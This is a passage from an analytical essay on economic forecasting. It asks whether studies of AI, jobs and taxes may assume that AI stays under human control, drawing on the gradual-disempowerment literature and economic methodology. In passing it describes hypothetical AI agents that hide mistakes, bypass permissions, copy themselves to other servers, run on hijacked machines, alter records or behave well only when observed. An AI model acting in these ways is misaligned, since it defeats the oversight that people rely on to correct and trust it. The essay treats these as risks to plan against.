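The last of these can easily be mistaken for a loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes people losing political influence along with their economic leverage, while the owners of AI gain both. But the owners gain power only if their AI does what they want. The remedies can also conflict. Breaking up an AI monopoly spreads power among more companies, but it also increases competition, which gives each company more reason to remove human supervisors who slow it down. A study that considers only concentrated ownership would recommend the break-up without accounting for this risk.

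### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or government without it.

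In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Firms sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because firms need their work. If AI does the work instead, workers no longer receive most of the money, and what they want has less effect on what firms produce.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who wants to crush a protest has to find police who will do it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would be in much the same position.

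An ideology that ruins everyone who believes it tends to die out with its believers. AI systems could remove this cultural safeguard by continuing to produce and spread such ideologies.

None of this requires an AI system to break its instructions. A bank that has a person check every loan loses business to one that doesn't. Students won't spend six years training for a profession that AI seems about to take over, so skilled people become scarce before AI can replace them. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the profit on lobbying, which makes it harder for governments to intervene. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. Those teams could win business even if their work increasingly departs from human values.

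Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment as people getting richer but directing less and less of the economy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that people decide how to spend 95 out of every 100 pounds and AI systems decide the other five. If people's spending grows by 3% a year and AI systems' spending by 20%, after 20 years people spend 80% more than at the start but direct only 47% of the total. After 30 years they direct 16%. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even while the economy booms.

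The usual objection to such scenarios is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their feedback only makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it, so that trends slow down, branch or reverse. This criticism is fair, and some of the British government's scenarios do include protests and anti-AI parties. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail.

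Who is right may depend on timing, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance that begins early therefore has a much better chance. The comparison with oil states is also less exact than it seems. Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy, although it was a democracy before it found the oil and still depends on its citizens' work. Jedlička's view is not very reassuring either, since he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict.

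Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and theory, so a finance ministry can't use their argument to estimate how probable this outcome is. But they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. A labour ministry could collect the last two by adding a couple of questions to an employer survey.

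### What happens to the policies

The last column of this table is a matter of judgement:

| Policy | Failure of control that justifies it | Would another risk justify it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI autonomy in critical systems | Sabotage, takeover, gradual disempowerment | Partly: ordinary errors, cyberattacks |
| Tests for misalignment before release | Deception, sabotage, takeover | Hardly |
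| Incident reporting | Deception, sabotage, accidents among agents | Yes: misuse, ordinary errors |
| Public funding of alignment research | Deception, sabotage, takeover | Partly: unreliable products, though companies have their own reasons to fix those |
| Capacity to shut systems down | Sabotage, takeover, accidents among agents | Yes: cyberattacks, ordinary malfunctions |
| International agreements to slow development | Takeover, gradual disempowerment | Partly: misuse, arms races, rapid job loss |

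Assuming that AI always obeys weakens the case for misalignment tests more than the case for any other policy, because it leaves only misuse tests worth funding. To test for misuse, an evaluator might ask a model for help with a weapon and check that it refuses. To test for misalignment, the evaluator gives the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to cheat, and watches what it does when it seems to be unobserved.

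A study that assumes AI stays controllable may still recommend some limits on autonomy, because they prevent ordinary accidents, but those limits can be too weak. Suppose that requiring a person to approve changes to a power grid costs £100 million a year and prevents ordinary accidents worth £40 million. A study that assumes control would recommend dropping the rule to save £60 million a year. But if losing control of the grid would cost £10 billion, the rule is worth keeping as long as it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least 0.6 percentage points. It is hard to know whether the rule would lower the risk that much, but a study that assumes control leaves the risk out of its calculation.

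Incident reporting and the capacity to shut systems down mostly remain when control is assumed, but their design depends on what officials are worried about. An incident form limited to injuries and financial losses would miss an agent that copied itself to another server and did no damage there. A hospital worried about outages can keep a second AI system in reserve, but that helps much less if both systems have the same hidden flaw. The hospital then needs staff who can work without either. Even in Augmented Growth, the scenario in which the Government Office for Science rates AI as most secure, many workers depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails.

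International agreements to slow AI development are harder to justify by job losses alone. A country that wants to protect jobs can slow the adoption of AI at home, whatever laboratories abroad do. It needs other countries to slow down mainly if their systems could be dangerous to everyone. In its Stalled Progress scenario, the World Economic Forum lists slower AI progress as an opportunity to agree on global standards before AI spreads widely. But technical and economic obstacles cause that slowdown, and the Forum doesn't propose that governments bring one about.

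Agreements would also be difficult to enforce. In Augmented Growth, allies share safety standards but can't easily confirm that everyone complies, and they increasingly suspect some countries of cheating. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them.

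### Nine strategies and one more future

The World Economic Forum offers businesses nine potential "no-regret" strategies for any of its four futures for jobs. It also says that the exercise should help leaders to "stress-test assumptions", and adding a fifth future fits that purpose. In it, the AI agents that firms rely on in 2029 turn out to have been hiding their mistakes and bypassing their permissions, and firms have a week to switch them off.

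| Strategy | If control fails |
|---|---|
| Start small, build fast, scale what works | Small experiments still look sound, but an agent can behave well in a trial and badly afterwards |
| Align technology and talent strategies | Helps if staff also learn to work without AI |
| Invest in human-AI collaboration and agentic workflows | Collaboration keeps people involved; agent-run workflows may be very costly to reverse |
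| Invest in data governance and infrastructure | Good records help investigators, unless agents can alter them |
| Anticipate talent needs | Does harm if the firm's forecast treats manual skills as obsolete |
| Strengthen culture and trust in emerging technologies | Guardrails and transparency help; extra trust makes warnings easier to dismiss |
| Prepare for different effects across occupations and markets | Helps if the firm also identifies which jobs it must be able to do by hand |
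| Design multi-generational workflows | Useful, but mostly in the opposite direction |
| Use strategic partnerships | Helps unless the partners depend on the same agents |

The Forum's eighth strategy is for older workers to learn from younger ones, who tend to know more about AI. In the week after the AI agents are switched off, the younger workers would need to learn from anyone who remembers how the firm operated before it had them.

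The Forum's advice to run small, controlled experiments, starting with the lowest-risk problems and learning from failure at low cost, is sensible whatever AI turns out to be like. Agent-run workflows do worst. Suppose one saves a company £50 million over five years but then costs £200 million to replace in a hurry if control fails. The investment pays on average as long as the chance of failure is below 25%, so it could be a reasonable bet, but the company would regret it if control failed.

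No list of strategies would work in every imaginable disaster, and the Forum claims only that these nine could help. Most of them could still help if control of AI failed, at least with a small addition. Nearly always, that addition is to keep people who can do the work without AI and give them regular practice. This costs money in all four of the Forum's futures, so it isn't a no-regret strategy either. It is closer to insurance, and a firm would buy it only if it thought control might fail.

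### Taxing AI profits

Many proposals for a world with less work involve taxing AI and giving the money to people. In the World Economic Forum's scenarios, some governments try AI dividends or a universal basic income, and others tax AI and its business uses. These are reasonable responses to unemployment if people still direct the income that AI produces.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) examines one such tax in enough detail to show where it depends on control. The paper proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A 10% tax on a customer's £1,000 bill for AI services would raise £100 for the government of the country where the customer used them. The companies that run the data centres would count the tokens and report the tax due, so that AI developers couldn't understate it.

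The tax works only if somebody pays for the AI's services and the data centres' records are accurate. An AI agent that ran copies of itself on hijacked servers would produce no bill. The tax also applies only to final consumption, not to services that one business buys from another. If AI systems came to do much of the economy's spending for purposes of their own, a government would first have to decide whether they counted as consumers, and then make them pay the tax.

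The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Irwin and colleagues build on, distinguish two stages. In the first, labour's share of income falls but people remain the main consumers. In the second, AGI both produces and consumes, and governments have to decide how much of its capital to "harvest", which they can do only if they are able to take it. Irwin and colleagues say they consider just the first stage because the second occurs only in the most extreme forecasts. They state this limit properly, and the token tax shouldn't be used as an answer to the second stage.

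Even if AI is perfectly obedient, taxing it also creates a political problem that Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Citizens who used to fund the government would live on its payments, so they would lose their economic leverage over it and it would gain leverage over them. Irwin and colleagues share this worry and conclude that governments should pass such taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after people. But passing a tax early doesn't give a later government a reason to keep spending the money on citizens whose work it no longer needs.

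Irwin and colleagues illustrate the danger with Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, and say that most people in such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Their situation is closer to relative disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same possibility on a larger scale, with people remaining prosperous but permanently losing influence over where civilisation goes.

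Redistribution can solve part of the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of gradual loss of control in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to survive. A reliable basic income would prevent that. Kulveit and colleagues also support progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important industries. But someone must still be able to make the government pay, and receiving a basic income doesn't give people that power.

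### Whether decision-makers read both literatures

An economist can fairly object that others, including the AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, already cover these risks. Nobody expects a labour market forecast to cover epidemics, because health ministries study them. This division of work is harmless if decision-makers read both kinds of study or someone combines the two for them.

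The evidence on this is indirect and mostly concerns authors. The World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs have 14 endnotes, none of which cites AI safety research. Two cite Anthropic, which publishes a good deal of that research, but for its work on productivity and economic policy. Authors can read more than they cite, and the Forum's risk report of the following week did cite *Gradual Disempowerment*. Conversely, Irwin and colleagues, writing for AI researchers, complain that work on AI safety has paid too little attention to economic risks.

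The British scenarios are the best evidence that one document can bring both subjects to officials. The Government Office for Science wants departments to use them as a shared baseline, and says departments have used the 2023 set widely. This shows that officials had the material on control, but not what they did with it. When the health department adapted the newer set, it turned the question of control into one about regulation. Better evidence would come from asking officials what they read before a particular decision, or from checking which studies ministries cite in their AI strategies.

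Reading both the AI safety and economics literatures wouldn't be enough if neither covers what a failure of control would do to jobs or tax revenue. Gradual disempowerment is especially easy to miss, because a safety institute that tests one model at a time could find every model obedient while a labour economist correctly reports that incomes are rising.

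## When holding control fixed is a fair choice

The labour economist who correctly reports that incomes are rising has a decent defence. Nobody asked her whether people could switch the AI off, she has no training in that subject, and no paper can cover everything. As an argument, the defence goes like this:

1. Every model holds some things fixed.
2. A question about jobs or growth can have a useful answer on the condition that AI stays under control.
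3. Specialists should divide the work, because each of them knows only part of it.

Conclusion: an economist may hold control fixed.

All three premises are true in some form, and they justify leaving control out of many studies. But they get weaker as the AI in a study becomes more capable.

### What an unrealistic assumption can do

Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, compares models to maps in an article for the World Economic Forum (2015). A cyclist needs a different map from a driver, and neither map shows everything. He advises economists to learn how causes work one at a time, then find out which ones matter in a particular setting. An economist who studies AI's effect on wages, assuming AI stays under control, follows at least the first half of this advice.

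Milton Friedman went further in a famous essay. Melitz's *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions* summarises him as saying that economists should test what a theory implies about the world, and that the truth or falsehood of its assumptions is "largely irrelevant". For example, a model of bread prices can treat all loaves as identical and still predict what happens when wheat gets more expensive.

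Friedman's test doesn't work well for control. A forecast that holds control fixed can be accurate every year until control fails, so its record is little guide to the year when that happens. If control had a 5% chance of failing each year, there would still be about a 60% chance that it held for ten years in a row. Nobody has yet seen an economy in which AI does most of the work, so the forecasts that rely most on control have no record.

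In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, Musgrave (1981) replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that a factor has hardly any effect on the result. Domain assumptions specify where a theory applies, and heuristic assumptions simplify the reasoning.

"AI stays under control" can mean three things, so an author who assumes it has to say which she means. She may mean that failures will be too small to alter the figures, which is a claim about the world that readers can ask her to support with evidence. She may mean that the figures apply only where control holds, which leaves open whether it will hold. Or she may be simplifying in order to get started, in which case she should later include a step in which control can fail, like the one Jones added to growth theory.

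Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantively change the conclusion. The Cato Institute quotes this definition and applies it to the minimum wage. The standard model assumes that employers take the going wage as given and concludes that a minimum wage reduces employment. If employers can influence wages, that conclusion doesn't hold, so the assumption is critical. Rodrik's definition is close to what the RAND planners meant by an important assumption.

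Rodrik, in *Second thoughts on economics rules*, accepts that an assumption can be critical for one question and harmless for another. The assumption that AI stays controllable is an example. In a growth model where machines can do every task, wages collapse no matter who directs the machines, but the owners get rich only if the machines work for them. An economist could therefore fairly hold control fixed in a paper's section on wages but not in its section on capital taxes, even though both sections use the same equations.

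In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2009) says she has long maintained that critics treat economics unfairly over its unrealistic assumptions. Her chapter discusses economic models and Galilean experiments, which remove other influences to study a single cause. For example, a physicist can roll a ball down a very smooth ramp to study gravity with almost no friction. The result is useful elsewhere because gravity pulls in the same way when there is more friction.

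Economics has few basic principles as dependable as gravity. In *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, Cartwright argues that economic models therefore need many structural assumptions to yield interesting conclusions, and that this makes the conclusions hard to apply to the real world. For example, the household in Korinek and Suh's growth model receives everything that AI produces because of one equation, and no known law about AI supports that equation. The model can show how fast the household's wealth would grow, but it can't show that AI would leave the wealth with the household.

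An assumption can also be fair in one decade and unfair in the next. Rodrik says the main macroeconomic models before the financial crisis did a poor job of representing how financial markets fail. In his view, they may have done reasonably well in the 1990s, became less useful as finance grew, and were largely irrelevant once the crisis struck. He would keep them because they will be useful again, but he thinks economists should have switched models when circumstances changed. The assumption that AI stays controllable could follow the same course. Economists can most easily ignore the question of control while the economy hardly depends on AI, and they may be used to ignoring it by the time the economy depends on AI more.

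### Decisions that come before the answer

Suppose an economist tells a labour ministry that, if AI stays under control, the country will need 200,000 fewer clerks by 2035. That is a good answer to a question about jobs, but whether the ministry can act on it depends on what it is deciding.

Assuming that AI stays controllable does little harm if the ministry is deciding whether to pay for clerks to retrain, because it can start next year, watch what happens and stop if things turn out differently. But if it is deciding whether to close the colleges that teach people to run an office without AI, it has to choose before anyone knows whether control will hold, and rebuilding the colleges might take ten years. For that decision, it needs to know what happens if control holds and if it fails, and roughly how likely each is.

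An answer that assumes AI stays controllable is enough if the ministry would do the same thing whether or not the assumption holds, or if it can wait to find out. Many decisions about jobs meet one of these conditions, but decisions to remove a fallback usually don't.

### What specialists hand to one another

Engineers routinely divide work with other specialists. An engineer can design a bridge to survive a six-metre flood without knowing much about rivers, because a hydrologist supplied that figure. If the river rises to eight metres, everyone will know that the hydrologist's figure was wrong.

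An economist who holds control fixed usually has no estimate from AI safety researchers to rely on. Those researchers haven't told economists that they can treat control as certain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood of losing it uncertain. The economist has made her own assumption about a question that belongs to another field. She could take a rough estimate from surveys of experts, but the answers vary so much that she would have to show her results for several values.

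Rodrik tells a story that applies to this premise. As a graduate student at Princeton, he used to pester his theorist friends about whether economists' methods were valid. One of them told him that it was "all about the division of labor". They would do economics as it was currently practised, and if a philosopher had a better idea, somebody would let them know. This arrangement is reasonable as long as somebody does let them know and they listen.

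The arrangement tends to fail when specialists give public advice. Rodrik compares economists with nuclear physicists, who may be excellent at physics but need to know about diplomacy and bureaucratic politics before they recommend a weapons programme. He also says economists in trade debates often keep their caveats to themselves for fear of helping the other side. He was writing about trade agreements, and nothing shows that economists deliberately hide their doubts about AI. But people can also leave a caveat out of a press release because they don't think it is important enough to include.

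### Kulveit's broad and narrow analysis

Jan Kulveit accepts much of this defence in his essay on AGI economics, where he allows narrow work as long as the economist marks its limits clearly. Rodrik similarly asks for "model commentary", the philosopher Uskali Mäki's phrase for an informed account of what a model is for and which parts of the world it resembles. Rodrik says that economists rarely provide one.

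A narrow analysis can support a policy that is sensible whether or not control holds. A finance ministry, for example, can decide whether its tax software should cope with a fall in wage income without studying military technology. Kulveit thinks forecasts and policy advice need a broad analysis, even if it leads economists into politics and military technology, but that seems too strong. Broadening the analysis also adds guesses in fields where an economist is an amateur, which gives her more chances to be wrong. Kulveit suggests using probabilities throughout, which is honest but won't make her estimates reliable.

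He mainly objects that people present narrow work as if it were broad. He calls this a motte-and-bailey fallacy, after a type of castle with a comfortable courtyard (the bailey) and a fortified mound (the motte) to retreat to under attack. The motte is the mathematics, which follows from its assumptions and which few people can fault. The bailey is the summaries, blog posts and tweets, which reach far more people and omit the assumptions.

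Some of the documents on AI and work fit this description. The World Economic Forum's short article about its four futures for jobs dropped the remark that control over AI agents was weakening. But Kulveit offers little evidence that the practice is as common as he believes. His essay gives two examples in a footnote, Acemoglu's productivity estimate and Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and leaves the detailed criticism to others. It is also hard to know how much blame authors deserve, because they write their own abstracts and conclusions but can't stop other people from quoting a single number.

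In a reply to a reader, Kulveit names Anton Korinek as the best example of an economist who avoids the mistake. This is a little surprising, because Korinek and Suh assume without comment that the household in their model keeps control of everything. Kulveit may have had in mind Korinek's work with Lee Lockwood, which considers a stage at which AGI consumes as well as produces. A careful economist can still point out most of a model's limits and miss its assumption about control.

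### Ten assumptions at 60%

Kulveit's calculation, in which ten assumptions that are each 60% likely all hold in only 0.6% of cases, makes the danger look enormous. But the result changes a great deal with what he assumes about the ten:

| The ten assumptions | Chance that the conclusion survives |
|---|---|
| Independent, and any false one reverses the conclusion (Kulveit's case) | 0.6% |
| Independent, and a false one reverses the conclusion one time in five | 43% |
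| Dependent on whether AI stays modest | 30% |
| All true together or all false together | 60% |
| In conflict, so that they can't all be true | 0% |

In the second row, each assumption has a 40% chance of being false and, if false, a 20% chance of reversing the conclusion. Each one therefore has an 8% chance of reversing it, and the chance that none of the ten does is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. Many false assumptions don't change the conclusion. For instance, economists may be wrong about how quickly lawyers will adopt AI and still be right that wages will fall.

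The third row is based on a hypothetical case in which AI's capabilities stay modest in half of all possible futures, and each assumption is then 95% likely to be true. In the other half, AI becomes extremely capable, and each assumption is only 25% likely to be true. The average is still 60%, but the assumptions now tend to be true or false together. All ten are true in 30% of cases, which is about fifty times Kulveit's figure.

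Nearly all of that 30% comes from the futures with modest AI, where all ten assumptions hold about 60% of the time. Where AI is extremely capable, they all hold about one time in a million. These numbers are invented, like Kulveit's, but the pattern seems right. A list of assumptions that is fairly safe in a study of office software can be nearly worthless in a study of AGI.

Kulveit himself raises the problem in the last row. His example is economists who rely on comparative advantage to keep human labour valuable while also assuming that firms can copy AI workers at will, which would undercut the first assumption.

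Stating a condition doesn't make it more likely to be true. An author who writes "if AI stays under control" won't be wrong just because control is lost, but a reader who wants to know what will happen still has to consider how likely AI is to stay under control.

### When fixing control changes the ranking

A scenario set can get the size of every gain wrong and still be useful, because people use it mostly to compare scenarios. The comparison holds only if the chance that control fails, and the damage if it does, do not depend on what the study varies.

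Let G be the gain in output if control holds, L the loss if it fails, and p the chance of failure. The average result is:

Average = (1 − p) × G − p × L

A study that holds control fixed reports only G. As an illustration, suppose that fast AI progress raises output by 7% if control holds, which has a 90% chance, and lowers it by 50% if control fails, which has a 10% chance. The average is 6.3% minus 5%, a gain of 1.3%. The next table compares this with slower progress, again with made-up numbers and a loss of 50% whenever control fails:

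| | Gain if control holds | Chance of failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 7% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Slow progress, equally risky | 3% | 10% | −2.3% |
| Slow progress, safer | 3% | 1% | 2.5% |

If fast and slow progress are equally risky, fast progress is still better. Its lead shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.6, so a study that ignored control would still rank the two correctly. If slow progress is safer, it comes out ahead, and the same study would recommend the worse option, because ignoring control overstates the result for fast progress by 5.7 points and for slow progress by only half a point.

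In the equally risky case, slow progress leads to an average loss of 2.3%, so the country would be better off without AI. A study that varied only the speed of progress would rank the scenarios correctly but miss this loss. Any claim that AI "adds" so many percent to output compares a world with AI to one without it, and nobody can lose control of AI in a world that doesn't have it. That comparison therefore always breaks the condition, even in a study with only one scenario.

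Averages also understate how much people dislike such gambles. For a planner with logarithmic utility, the gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 7% and a 10% chance of losing 50% is about as bad as a certain loss of 0.8%.

There are good reasons to expect faster AI progress to make control more likely to fail, since supervisors have less time to learn and the systems are harder to check. Wider adoption mostly increases the damage a failure would cause, just as building more houses behind a levee increases the damage from a flood.

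The most prosperous scenario might instead be the safest, if AI spread widely only where it had proved reliable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect businesses to avoid AI that they can't control, and PwC gives the largest gains to the scenario in which companies behave most responsibly. In that case, ignoring control would make the gloomier scenarios look better than they should. But adoption would follow reliability only if employers could tell which AI is reliable, and in the British Take-Off scenario they can't.

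Holding control fixed is safe in some comparisons. Whether a payroll tax or a sales tax would raise more money from AI firms probably has little effect on whether anyone can switch the AI off. The same goes for which regions lose the most clerical jobs.

An author who suspects that the condition fails can report the chance of disaster at which her conclusion would change, without estimating the chance itself. Readers can then compare that threshold with their own estimates. In the illustration, fast progress is better than the safer kind of slow progress as long as its chance of failure is below about 8%, and better than having no AI as long as that chance is below about 12%.

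### Four conditions

Holding control fixed seems fair if a study meets four conditions, which follow from the objections above:

- The study states the condition, so that readers know whether control is a claim about the world or a limit on the results.
- Control is plausible for AI as capable as the study imagines, over the period it covers.
- The chance and cost of failure don't depend on what the study varies, or the author explains which results this favours.
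- The advice repeats the condition, because many people read only the advice.

The table applies them to Acemoglu's ten-year productivity estimate, Restrepo's model of an AGI economy, and an imaginary national strategy that recommends the fastest of three speeds of AI adoption up to 2040:

| | Productivity estimate | AGI growth model | National strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated? | Not in the formula | The abstract states only the technical premise | "Appropriate safeguards", in a footnote |
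| Plausible? | Yes, for AI assistants | Nobody knows | Doubtful by 2040 |
| Independent? | Nearly, while the stakes are small | Doubtful | No |
| Repeated in the advice? | One sentence would do | Essential if anyone bases taxes on it | No |

Acemoglu could reasonably hold control fixed in his estimate, mainly because firms could take most of the work back from AI assistants. The choice would be fair if he added a sentence explaining that the estimate covers AI that people check and can do without. Kulveit, however, puts the chance that its central assumptions hold at around one in a thousand, presumably because he expects AI not to stay so limited for ten years. If he is right, both the gain and the danger are larger than the estimate implies. Control was also easier to take for granted when Acemoglu wrote his first draft in 2024 than after AI agents broke into real companies during tests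 in 2026, so anyone who still uses the estimate in 2030 ought to reconsider whether holding control fixed is fair.

The AGI growth model is harder to judge. Restrepo separates work into "bottleneck" tasks, which are essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary tasks, which aren't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. If the economy can't keep growing unless AI's decisions are checked, then checking is bottleneck work, and in the model AI takes it over too. Human supervisors would then disappear as a result of the growth the model describes, so it would be odd to treat control as fixed and independent of that growth.

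Holding control fixed doesn't affect Restrepo's results on wages, which would be the same whoever directed the computers, so his model is fair for that narrow question. It would be fair to conclude from the model that a government could live on taxes from the owners of computing power only with the stated condition that the owners are still in charge.

Holding control fixed is least fair in the national strategy, and repeating the condition on every page wouldn't change that. A government partly decides how likely control is to fail, by setting the pace of adoption, paying inspectors and keeping fallbacks. If the fastest option had the figures in the illustration, and the government could cut the chance of failure from 10% to 5%, the average gain would rise from 1.3% to about 4.2%. That increase would not appear in a strategy that holds control fixed, so the government might well cut the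 inspectors to save money.

A small country has a better excuse for assuming that AI stays controllable, because it has little influence over how foreign laboratories train their models. But it still chooses how much to rely on those models, and so how much it would lose if they failed. A labour economist can leave the problem of control to safety researchers, but the country can't, because its national strategy is supposed to combine both kinds of work. The strategy's chapter on retraining can hold control fixed if another chapter covers what happens when control fails, and if whoever chooses the speed of adoption has read both.
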